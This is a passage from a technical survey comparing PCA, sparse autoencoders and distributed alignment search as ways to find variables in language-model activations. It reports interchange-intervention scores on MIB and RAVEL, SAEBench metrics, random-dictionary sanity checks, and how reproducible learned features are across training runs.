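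A principal component can't lose a feature in this way, because its coefficient is computed with the same projection on every input. If "starts with S" lies partly along the component, it contributes to the coefficient on "short" as it does on any other word that starts with S. But every other feature that overlaps with the component contributes to the coefficient too.

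## Do the components match the variables the model uses?

A component can have an accurate description even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose a latent is active exactly when an addition needs a carry. The description "sums with a carry" would score very well, but the model may compute the answer without that latent. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, similarly point out that a classifier trained on activations can detect a property that the network may not use. Researchers therefore change the component and check whether the output changes as the description predicts. In these tests, principal components and SAE latents have mostly done no better than the raw coordinates of the activation.

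### Swapping a variable between two inputs

The usual test is the *interchange intervention*, which copies part of an activation from one input into another. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, explain it with an addition problem. The hypothesis is that a model adds the way children learn to at school. It adds the ones digits, stores whether there is a carry, and uses the carry when it adds the tens. In 17 + 25 there is a carry, and the answer is 42. In 30 + 47 there is none. If the carry in 17 + 25 were missing and everything else stayed the same, the answer would be 32. The test goes as follows:

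1. Run the model on 30 + 47 and record the coefficients of the components that supposedly hold the carry.
2. Run it on 17 + 25 and, at the same layer, overwrite the coefficients of those components with the recorded ones.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the model answers 32.

If $x$ is the activation on 17 + 25 and $x'$ the activation on 30 + 47, the edited activation is

$$\tilde x = x+\sum_i m_i\,\big(z_i(x')-z_i(x)\big)\,d_i,$$

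where $m_i$ is 1 for the components to swap and 0 for the rest. The score is the share of input pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer. Because the new coefficients come from a real input, the test avoids values that the component never takes, which setting it to zero might not.

Coverage matters here too. If every $m_i$ is 1, PCA turns $x$ into exactly $x'$, but a sparse autoencoder leaves the part of $x$ that it fails to reconstruct unchanged. Suppose the carry shifts the activation along some direction, and the dictionary can reconstruct only 60% of that shift. Then even the best choice of latents moves the activation only 60% of the way, and later layers may still add the carry.

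### Models, tasks and masks in MIB

Mueller and colleagues tested four language models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and GPT-2. They used five tasks:

- science questions for schoolchildren with four options, from a dataset called ARC Easy;
- simple multiple-choice questions about the color of an object, where the prompt itself contains the answer;
- addition of numbers with up to two digits;
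- facts about cities (country, continent and language), from the benchmark that Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *RAVEL*;
- sentences such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", which should continue with "Anna".

For the multiple-choice tasks, the hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up the letter at that position. A well-chosen pair of prompts can separate these two variables. Suppose the first prompt has options A, B, C and D, with D correct, and the second has P, Q, R and S, with Q correct. If we copy the position from the second prompt into the first, the model should answer B, but if we copy the answer letter, it should answer Q.

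PCA and SAEs don't indicate which of their components hold the position, so Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to choose them. Each component gets a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, which at first blends the two coefficients. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers so that the model gives the predicted answers on training pairs, and a temperature setting gradually pushes them towards 0 or 1. They applied the same procedure to the raw coordinates. The training didn't penalize choosing many components, so a high score means that some subset carries the variable, but that subset may be far too large for anyone to read.

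The supervised method is *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which also learns the directions. It starts with $k$ random perpendicular directions, swaps the activation's coordinates along them between pairs of inputs, and adjusts the directions until the model gives the predicted answers. Mueller and colleagues set $k$ to 16 for the position and the carry, to half the number of activation dimensions for the answer letter, and to an eighth of that number for the city facts.

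### The scores

The table gives the percentage of swaps with the predicted result, averaged over layers. "Whole activation" means copying everything.

| Task and variable | Model | Raw coordinates | PCA | SAE | DAS | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy, answer | Gemma-2 | 82 | 78 | 70 | 88 | 63 |
| ARC Easy, answer | Llama-3.1 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 88 | 68 |
| ARC Easy, position | Gemma-2 | 63 | 64 | 54 | 76 | 43 |
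| ARC Easy, position | Llama-3.1 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 74 | 47 |
| Multiple choice, answer | Gemma-2 | 84 | 57 | 73 | 95 | 61 |
| Multiple choice, answer | Llama-3.1 | 86 | 65 | 80 | 94 | 77 |
| Multiple choice, answer | Qwen-2.5 | 46 | 22 | – | 86 | 35 |
| Multiple choice, position | Gemma-2 | 63 | 52 | 51 | 77 | 44 |
| Multiple choice, position | Llama-3.1 | 66 | 53 | 58 | 77 | 46 |
| Multiple choice, position | Qwen-2.5 | 60 | 54 | – | 78 | 49 |
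| Addition, carry | Gemma-2 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 31 | 29 |
| Addition, carry | Llama-3.1 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 54 | 35 |
| City, continent | Gemma-2 | 66 | 63 | 64 | 75 | 48 |
| City, continent | Llama-3.1 | 68 | 62 | 64 | 75 | 53 |
| City, country | Gemma-2 | 53 | 47 | 49 | 57 | 49 |
| City, country | Llama-3.1 | 53 | 48 | 50 | 58 | 47 |
| City, language | Gemma-2 | 54 | 50 | 53 | 62 | 45 |
| City, language | Llama-3.1 | 58 | 53 | 55 | 63 | 47 |

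Raw coordinates beat SAE latents in all 16 comparisons and principal components in 16 of 18. This is a poor result for both methods, since the coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. DAS beats raw coordinates in every row but one, so better directions exist, but neither PCA nor the SAEs found them.

In their summary, Mueller and colleagues rank SAE latents below every method except copying the whole activation, on all tasks other than multiple choice. But in their results, SAEs score higher than PCA in 10 of 16 comparisons, including all six on city facts, where they lead by 1 to 3 points. PCA leads by more on ARC Easy, by 8 to 17 points.

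The training data may explain much of this pattern. The principal components came from each task's own prompts, while the SAEs, from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, were trained on general text. ARC Easy has thousands of examples, enough to estimate the main directions of variation in the activations being tested. The simple multiple-choice task has only about a hundred, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that this is why PCA did so badly there. A few hundred activations can determine at most a few hundred directions, while Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions.

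At the best layer, rather than on average, PCA nearly matches DAS at finding the position on ARC Easy with Llama-3.1 (83% against 84%). The SAE latents reach 67%, less than the 72% for copying the whole activation. They also do worse than copying the whole activation at finding the position on the other multiple-choice task, and this holds for both models with SAEs. This is surprising because the mask is free to select every latent. A likely reason is that part of the position is in the SAE's leftover error, which no choice of latents can copy. Poor training of the mask could also contribute.

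The best layer isn't informative for the answer letter. The last layer's activation at the last token determines the next word, so copying the whole activation has to change the answer.

The score for the "Anna and Tom" sentences is different. In GPT-2, four attention heads carry two signals, the position and the identity of the repeated name. Mueller and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts from these signals how strongly the model prefers one name to the other, and measured the squared difference between the prediction and the result of each swap. For the position signal, the errors were 2.20 with DAS, 2.22 with raw coordinates, 2.24 with PCA and 2.45 with whole heads. For the identity signal they were, in the same order, 2.08, 2.35, 2.33 and 2.82. The comparison did not include SAEs.

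### When a successful swap misleads

The carry shows how the choice of input pairs can produce a false success. Half of the addition pairs keep the tens digits fixed and change only whether there is a carry, for example 17 + 75 = 92 and 11 + 71 = 82. Swaps in the middle layers of Llama-3.1 seemed to work on these pairs, but copying either the carry or the answer's tens digit from 11 + 71 into 17 + 75 should give 82. With 17 + 25 and 30 + 47, copying the carry from the second sum into the first should give 32, while copying the answer's tens digit should give 72. The swaps failed completely on random pairs, where the two kinds of copying should give different results. The models may have no carry variable, or they may store it in a form that no set of directions captures. The low scores for PCA and SAEs on this task are therefore not evidence against either method.

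Conversely, a method can score well by changing nothing. *PLOT* (2026) criticizes MIB and earlier work for mixing pairs where the output should change with pairs where it should stay the same. In MIB's city task, half the prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half about another one. A mask that selects no components gets the second half right and so scores about 50%. PCA's scores of 47% and 48% for the country, and the SAEs' 49% and 50%, are no better. *PLOT* tests each method on the two groups separately, although most of its main accuracy figures are averages over both.

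A swap can also work through directions that the model doesn't normally use for the variable. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 or 1 depending on the variable, but later layers ignore it. Later layers do respond to the second, but it is 0 on every input in the task. Now take the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and use it to copy from $(1,0)$ into $(-1,0)$. The edited activation is

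$$(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1).$$

The second coordinate has changed from 0 to 1, so the output changes, even though the model was not using the variable at this layer. DAS could choose this direction, because it selects directions by their effect on the output. PCA would instead choose the first coordinate, the only one along which the activations vary, and swapping that one correctly has no effect. Muratore and Mathis cite work by Makelov and colleagues as a warning about such unrelated pathways. Some of DAS's lead in MIB may come from them, but we can't tell how much from the accuracy score alone.

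### Later results on the same tasks

MIB accepts new submissions, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used it. One team entered two methods for finding variables. Both improved considerably on the earlier scores by using low-dimensional and non-linear maps instead of a plain set of directions. Muratore and Mathis avoid non-linear maps because a successful swap proves less when the map is more flexible. A flexible enough map can compute a carry from the digits even if the model never does.

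DAS needs the correct answer for every swap, which usually means writing a program that solves the task. Muratore and Mathis's method needs only a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. For multiple choice, the list is the four letters in the prompt, and the rule is that after the swap, the model's answer to the first prompt should move to the position it chose in the second. The method reads that position from the model's probabilities. On MIB it does about as well as supervised alignment with the same amount of data and training. It can also study questions the model gets wrong, which MIB leaves out. On science questions, it followed the model's own answers, including the wrong ones, better than directions trained on the correct answers did.

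SAEs have done better in at least one other study. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used the same kind of sentence in GPT-2 and built a supervised dictionary to compare with. For each value of a variable, such as "the recipient is Anna", they took the average activation over the prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average:

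$$u_{\text{Anna}}=\mathbb E[x\mid \text{recipient is Anna}]-\mathbb E[x].$$

An editor can then replace Anna with Mary by subtracting one such vector and adding another. Some SAEs trained on prompts from the task, including some top-$k$ SAEs, could edit the variables about as well as this dictionary. MIB's SAEs were not trained on the tasks, so its results show how general-purpose dictionaries perform and may understate how well SAEs can do when their training data match the task.

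### Changing one fact and leaving the others alone

The original RAVEL benchmark tests separation more directly than MIB does. It covers five types of entity, including cities (3,552 of them), and each type has several attributes. To swap only the continent of Paris, for example, we take the activation at the last token of "Paris" and replace its continent components with those from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia" when asked for the continent of Paris, but still answer "French" when asked what people in Paris speak. The *cause* score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended, and the *isolation* score is the share that leave the other attributes intact. The final score is the average of the two.

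Huang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, first on entities that the methods had not seen in training and then on new prompts:

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Raw coordinates, trained mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Multi-task DAS adds a penalty for changing the other attributes. As in MIB, a method that changes nothing would score about 50, because its isolation score would be 100 and its cause score near 0. PCA scores well below 50 and no better than copying the whole activation. The SAE scores 8 to 9 points higher than PCA but still below 50, so its swaps disrupted the other attributes more than they changed the intended one.

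The selection method probably lowered the scores of both PCA and the SAEs. Huang and colleagues chose principal components and SAE latents with a classifier that predicts the attribute, so they may have picked components that contain the information but have little effect on the output. Raw coordinates had the advantage of a mask trained on actual swaps. When Mueller and colleagues trained a mask for all three, the SAEs' lead over PCA shrank to 1 to 3 points.

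A perfect score may also be impossible. All five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language, and latitude from longitude, even though their training objectives differed. If the model stores two attributes together, no faithful decomposition can separate them. Scores also depend on the layer. With multi-task DAS, the isolation score for country rose from 0.5 to 0.8 between layers 8 and 16.

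### Sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation

MIB and RAVEL each test only a few variables. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 SAEs of seven types on eight metrics, mostly at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. One metric is a version of RAVEL with a trained mask. Others use labelled text to test whether a small group of latents captures a concept.

*Sparse probing* covers 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a biography describes a nurse or whether a text is in French. For each question, the researchers average every latent over the tokens of a text, pick the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples, and train a classifier on those $k$ averages. With $k=1$, high accuracy means a single latent nearly matches the concept.

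*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) checks whether different concepts have different latents. The researchers train one classifier per class, say for five professions, and find the 20 latents that contribute most to each. They then set the latents for class $i$ to zero and measure every classifier again. If $A_j$ is the accuracy of classifier $j$ and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy without the latents for class $i$, the score is the average loss of accuracy in the matching classifier minus the average loss in the others:

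$$\text{TPP}=\operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j-A_{i,j})-\operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(A_j-A_{i,j}).$$

Suppose deleting the latents for "dentist" lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy from 95% to 80% and every other classifier's by 2 points. This class then contributes $0.15-0.02=0.13$. If the deletion lowered every classifier's accuracy by 15 points, the class would contribute 0.

*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) works in a similar way. It starts with a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, which therefore confuses profession with gender. The researchers delete latents related to gender and measure how much of the lost accuracy on profession this restores. A score of 1 means the classifier does as well as one trained on profession alone.

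All three tests measure classifiers that the researchers trained. TPP and SCR delete latents, but they record only the effect on those classifiers and never run the rest of the language model. The three tests therefore show whether a dictionary separates concepts that people have labelled, not whether the model computes with those latents. Swaps like those in RAVEL can test that.

### Where PCA stands on SAEBench

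Karvonen and colleagues evaluated PCA as if it were an SAE. They fitted it to 200 million activations and treated each principal component as a latent. The encoder is the PCA matrix, the decoder is its transpose, and the offset is the mean. PCA reconstructs the activations perfectly in this setup, but its L0 is about 2,304, the full width of the model. They recommend comparing SAEs whose L0 is between 20 and 200.

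PCA therefore gets the best possible loss-recovered score by construction. On automated interpretability, PCA, MLP neurons and the raw coordinates all do much worse than the Gemma Scope SAEs. On sparse probing with $k=1$, the raw coordinates reach only 65% accuracy, well below every SAE. SAEs also beat PCA on sparse probing, and their lead grows substantially as $k$ rises from 1 to 5. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that SAEs are especially good at capturing concepts that need several latents, but acknowledge that baseline methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks.

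The raw coordinates do badly here but did well in MIB, which makes sense because sparse probing allows only one component, while MIB's mask allows any number. A large mask can easily copy a concept spread over hundreds of coordinates, but a probe on any one of them can barely detect it. SAE latents are better at concentrating a concept in a few places, which makes it easier for a person to find, but those few latents may leave out part of what the model uses.

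The best L0 also differs between metrics. Automated interpretability scores tend to be higher for sparser SAEs. RAVEL and TPP scores were highest when more than 400 latents were active, above the usual range. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that strong sparsity forces several concepts into one latent.

### Matryoshka SAEs

If better reconstruction meant better concepts, SAE developers could simply minimize the error at a given L0. The clearest counterexample is the *Matryoshka SAE*, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues named after Russian nesting dolls. Its dictionary contains a series of smaller dictionaries, for instance the first 2,000 latents, the first 8,000 and all 65,000. Each has to reconstruct the activation on its own, so the loss adds up the errors at every size:

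$$\mathcal L=\sum_{m}\Big\lVert x-b-\sum_{i\le m}z_i\,d_i\Big\rVert_2^2.$$

The smallest dictionary has to spend its few latents on general features, and the larger ones can add detail.

This discourages absorption. In the toy example of Chanin and colleagues, the specific feature is present on 5% of inputs and always comes with the general one. Suppose the small dictionary has only the general latent. If that latent is on whenever the general feature is present, the small dictionary's squared error on inputs with both features is 1, because only the specific feature is missing. If the specific latent has absorbed the general feature, the general latent is off on these inputs and the error is 2. Absorption therefore adds $0.05\times1=0.05$ to the average loss. It doesn't increase an ordinary SAE's reconstruction error, because the full dictionary reconstructs both features perfectly either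 way.

At 65,000 latents and the usual L0, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed Gemma-2-2B's activations less well than ordinary top-$k$ SAEs, but had the best scores for absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. When Karvonen and colleagues widened the other types of SAE from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption got worse and SCR usually did too. With the same widening, Matryoshka SAEs generally improved on SCR and lost only a little on absorption.

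Matryoshka SAEs often did no better than the others above an L0 of 200, and their lead in SCR disappeared on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think that a model of that size may represent concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work.

### Whitening the activations first

PCA can also improve a sparse dictionary by preparing its input. *Whitening* rotates the activations onto their principal components and divides each coefficient by its standard deviation:

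$$x_{\text{white}}=D^{-1/2}E^T(x-\mu).$$

The columns of $E$ are the principal directions, and $D$ holds their variances. Afterwards every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated. Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs on whitened activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, undid the whitening after the decoder, and measured the reconstruction error in the original space. The averages over both models, with and without whitening, were:

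| Metric | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | Top-$k$ | Top-$k$, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| SCR | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening made both types of SAE slightly less accurate at reconstruction but better at sparse probing. Without whitening, a few high-variance directions can dominate the encoder's input, and the SAE can easily miss a feature along a low-variance direction. But some low-variance directions contain only noise, and Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitened SAEs lose accuracy by using capacity on them.

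The gains in SCR and TPP were significant only for ReLU SAEs. Their TPP rose by 372%, but from near zero, and on both metrics the whitened ReLU SAEs still scored below top-$k$ SAEs trained on ordinary activations.

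## Can the standard scores tell a meaningful decomposition from an arbitrary one?

Scores for reconstruction, legibility and editing are only useful if an arbitrary decomposition would do badly on them. In 2026, researchers tested this with artificial data, partly random dictionaries and repeated training runs. Some largely random dictionaries scored nearly as well as trained ones, and two popular metrics sometimes rank worse dictionaries above better ones. Comparing components across training runs catches some failures that these scores miss.

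### A test with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from known features: 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. On each input, about 20 features were active at varying strengths, and the activation was their sum. They trained four types of SAE to find the directions: top-$k$, Matryoshka, BatchTopK (which keeps $k$ latents per input only on average over a batch) and JumpReLU (which learns a threshold for each latent). Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data.

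When all features were equally common, top-$k$ recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent whose cosine similarity to them was above 0.8.

In real text, a few features are common and most are rare. To imitate this, Korznikov and colleagues gave the features frequencies ranging from one input in 16 to one in 316,000. All four types now explained about 71% of the variance. Top-$k$ recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered only 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

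The frequencies help explain how a dictionary can miss so many features and still reconstruct well. They are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over 4.3 powers of ten, so the most common fraction $q$ of the features accounts for about

$$1-10^{-4.3q}$$

of all feature activity. For $q=0.08$, this is 55%. A dictionary that contains only the most common 8% of the features therefore covers more than half of the activity. It can approximate part of the rest by combining latents that match no true feature.

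The gap would be even wider for PCA. With all 100 components it reconstructs every activation exactly, but 100 perpendicular directions can match at most about 3% of 3,200 features.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried artificial data in which some features depend on others or tend to occur together. Top-$k$ again recovered the features best and Matryoshka worst. At an L0 of 20, ranking the four types by variance explained gave the same order as ranking them by recovery. So comparing the variance explained by different dictionaries can still help, even though a value of 71% doesn't show that a dictionary has found the features.

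### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used partly random SAEs as controls:

- The *frozen decoder* keeps its random initial directions, and only the encoder learns.
- The *frozen encoder* keeps its random encoder weights. Training can change the directions and the threshold at which each latent becomes active, but not what the latent responds to.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* learns everything, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

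These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, $k=1$ | Sparse probing, $k=5$ | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues compare the trained SAE with the best control on each metric. The best control scored 0.87 to the SAE's 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 to 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 to 0.72 on RAVEL.

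But no single control matches the trained SAE on every metric. The soft-frozen decoder does as well as the trained SAE on RAVEL, but its 0.66 on sparse probing is about what the raw coordinates of the activation score on SAEBench. The frozen decoder does better than the soft-frozen one on probing, but its RAVEL score of 0.55 is barely above the 0.5 a method would get by changing nothing. The frozen decoder's directions aren't wholly arbitrary, because this version draws them at random from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. With uniformly random directions, the variance explained falls to 0.43.

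At a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, every SAE in the same comparison scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on RAVEL, including the fully trained ones. These results provide little evidence about editing, because the test can't separate trained SAEs from random ones if none of them can edit the attributes.

Korznikov and colleagues trained three SAEs of each kind and made 30 comparisons between trained SAEs and controls. The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30, and did significantly better on sparse probing in 21 and on RAVEL in 20.

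### How a nearly frozen dictionary still learns

A cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves more freedom than it seems to. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $f$ a feature perpendicular to it. The constraint allows the direction

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,f,$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so almost any feature is nearly perpendicular to $r$, and any latent can turn this far towards it.

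Several such latents can reconstruct the feature together. If $m$ latents share the same $f$ and have perpendicular starting directions, their useful parts add up in one direction, while their random parts spread over many. With the best coefficients, the share of the feature's squared length that they miss is

$$\frac{16}{9m+16}.$$

One latent misses 64%, four miss 31% and ten miss 15%. An SAE with 160 active latents per token has room for a good deal of this duplication.

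Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has less than a one in $10^{315}$ chance of lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting directions. They conclude that the soft-frozen decoder must do well without finding the features' directions. But the calculation rules out only similarities of 0.8 or more, and a latent with a similarity of 0.6 to a feature has still learned something.

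The encoder of a soft-frozen SAE is also free to learn. It determines when a latent is active, and automated interpretability and sparse probing depend on that rather than on the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction. A latent can therefore respond reliably to a property while its direction remains mostly random. The SAE with a frozen encoder is the stricter control for legibility. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

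The controls show that a high score alone doesn't establish that a dictionary's directions are features of the model. Trained SAEs may still be less arbitrary than random ones. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary training relies heavily on the random start. One JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, when most of its directions had hardly moved, and 86% by the end.

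### Random models and mismatched labels

Another control randomizes the language model instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In the larger models, the latents' fuzzing scores were close to those from the trained models, but the gap was clearer in the smallest.

Part of the explanation is that the text itself has structure. A random network still gives the same word similar activations each time, so a latent may respond to a single word, which is easy to describe. When the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores fell to near chance. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few, a difference the fuzzing score did not capture.

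High scores can also come from components that are active on almost everything. *SAE-Audit* (2026) checks for this by testing each component on passages written to fit a different component's label. Neurons and random directions still scored 36–66%, compared with 2–4% for SAE latents. Without this check, neurons and random directions would look much more readable than they are.

### Chanin's audit of SAEBench

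Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked the metrics themselves. He scored one public SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times with different random seeds for the evaluation, and worked out how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable:

| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, $k=1$ | 0.763 | 0.004 |
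| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing on 5 datasets, $k=1$ | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR), 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAE and the frozen decoder differ by 0.029 on the five-dataset probing test, which by this standard is too small a difference to detect reliably in one run. TPP is far worse, because its smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself.

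A repeatable metric can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 known features. He compared each SAE's score with how closely its directions matched the true ones. For features the SAEs had room to represent, the rank correlation between the sparse probing score and this match was between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on the task and $k$.

TPP and SCR did much worse. With 10 latents, TPP's correlation with the match was about zero. SCR's was 0.65 with 10 latents but −0.64 with 500, where better dictionaries tended to score lower. Even with 10 latents, a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR. On Gemma-2-2B, both metrics, computed with 500 latents, fell during training. Chanin recommends dropping both metrics.

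This weakens some of the evidence for particular SAE designs. Part of Matryoshka SAEs' lead on SAEBench came from SCR and TPP, and both metrics were also part of the evidence for whitening the activations. The sparse-probing gain from whitening is more reliable, because it was about 0.055 and the smallest reliable difference is 0.035.

The larger sparse-probing test did best, but it also has limits. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three runs of each. Only seven of 34 metrics separated the versions with any confidence: four measures of reconstruction, RAVEL, and the larger probing test with $k=1$ and $k=5$. He couldn't test automated interpretability or RAVEL against known features, because both need real language. So RAVEL is precise, but nobody has shown that its scores track the recovery of true features.

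### Does a second run find the same components?

If a component belongs to the model, independent attempts to find it should give the same result. PCA has no random start, so repeating it on the same data gives the same directions, apart from their signs. Testing PCA this way therefore requires a new sample of activations.

Take two perpendicular directions with true variances $\lambda_1>\lambda_2$. In a sample of $N$ activations, their estimated covariance is off by about $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2/N}$, which turns the estimated axes by about

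$$\theta=\tfrac12\arctan\frac{2\varepsilon}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}.$$

With 10,000 activations, the PCA axes turn by 0.4 degrees when the variances are 4 and 1, and by about 30 degrees when they are 1.00 and 0.99. PCA's leading components are therefore usually repeatable, but later components with similar variances may not be.

Repeatability is no guarantee of meaning, though. PCA can return the same mixture of two features every time.

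SAEs start from random weights, and different starts can lead to different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of top-$k$ SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched latents between the two SAEs in each pair to maximize total similarity, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this standard, 42% of the latents were shared in Pythia-160M and 30% in Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 latents for the latter.

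Training more SAEs kept producing new latents. Across nine runs on Pythia-160M, an average of about 35% of each dictionary's latents appeared in no other run. These latents were harder to describe on average, but some had clear meanings. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. A single SAE therefore misses some readable latents that another run would find.

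The 0.7 threshold also rules out the nearly frozen dictionaries. Suppose latents from two runs both have a cosine similarity of $a$ with the same feature, and the rest of each direction is random. Their similarity with each other is then about $a^2$, which is 0.36 for soft-frozen latents with $a=0.6$. To reach 0.7, both latents need a similarity of at least 0.84 with the feature.

The threshold also explains why Ghosh and colleagues found so few matches between SAEs trained on 5 million and 500 million tokens. Without it, a latent counts as matched if its encoder and decoder are both paired with those of the same latent in the other SAE, and the share of matching latents rises from 2% to 67%. Ghosh and colleagues prove that such dictionaries converge with enough data if the best dictionary is unique and training finds it, but real SAEs may meet neither condition.

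The sparsity setting also affects how many latents recur across training runs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three top-$k$ SAEs at each of several sparsity levels on Pythia-70M. About 64% of the latents recurred in every run with $k=64$ and 56% with $k=128$, but only 3% with $k=256$. Six statistics from a single run predicted fairly well which latents would recur, so developers may not always need several runs.

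### Do the runs agree on subspaces?

Two runs can produce groups of latents that have no latent in common but span the same space, just as PCA determines a plane but not its axes when two variances are equal. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that this accounts for much of the difference between SAEs.

When 96 top-$k$ SAEs were trained on GPT-2 and their latents were matched by decoder direction alone, about 52% of the latents were stable, meaning that they recurred in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also described other runs' unstable latents well.

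An artificial example shows how this can happen. Gerasimov and colleagues placed 80 features in general directions in 32 dimensions and another 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 features in nearly every run. In the plane, the learned directions varied between runs, and a given latent recurred only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, however, the unstable latents have an effective dimension of about 460, or 60% of the activation's 768 dimensions. Agreement on such a large space is much weaker evidence of shared structure than agreement on a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove every unstable latent arises in this way.

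They also found that removing stable latents damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and repeatability across whole dictionaries. The most important latents can still be unstable, because different runs rebuild the first principal component from different latents.

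Stability can also cost coverage. These are results from Gerasimov and colleagues for dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2:

| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| Top-$k$ | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| Top-$k$ | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

Training several SAEs may avoid this drawback. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents that recurred most often across runs, built a new dictionary from them and trained it briefly. The new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

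Measuring stability also exposed the random-model problem. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the latents could still get high detection scores, but very few were stable.

### Do matching latents have the same effect?

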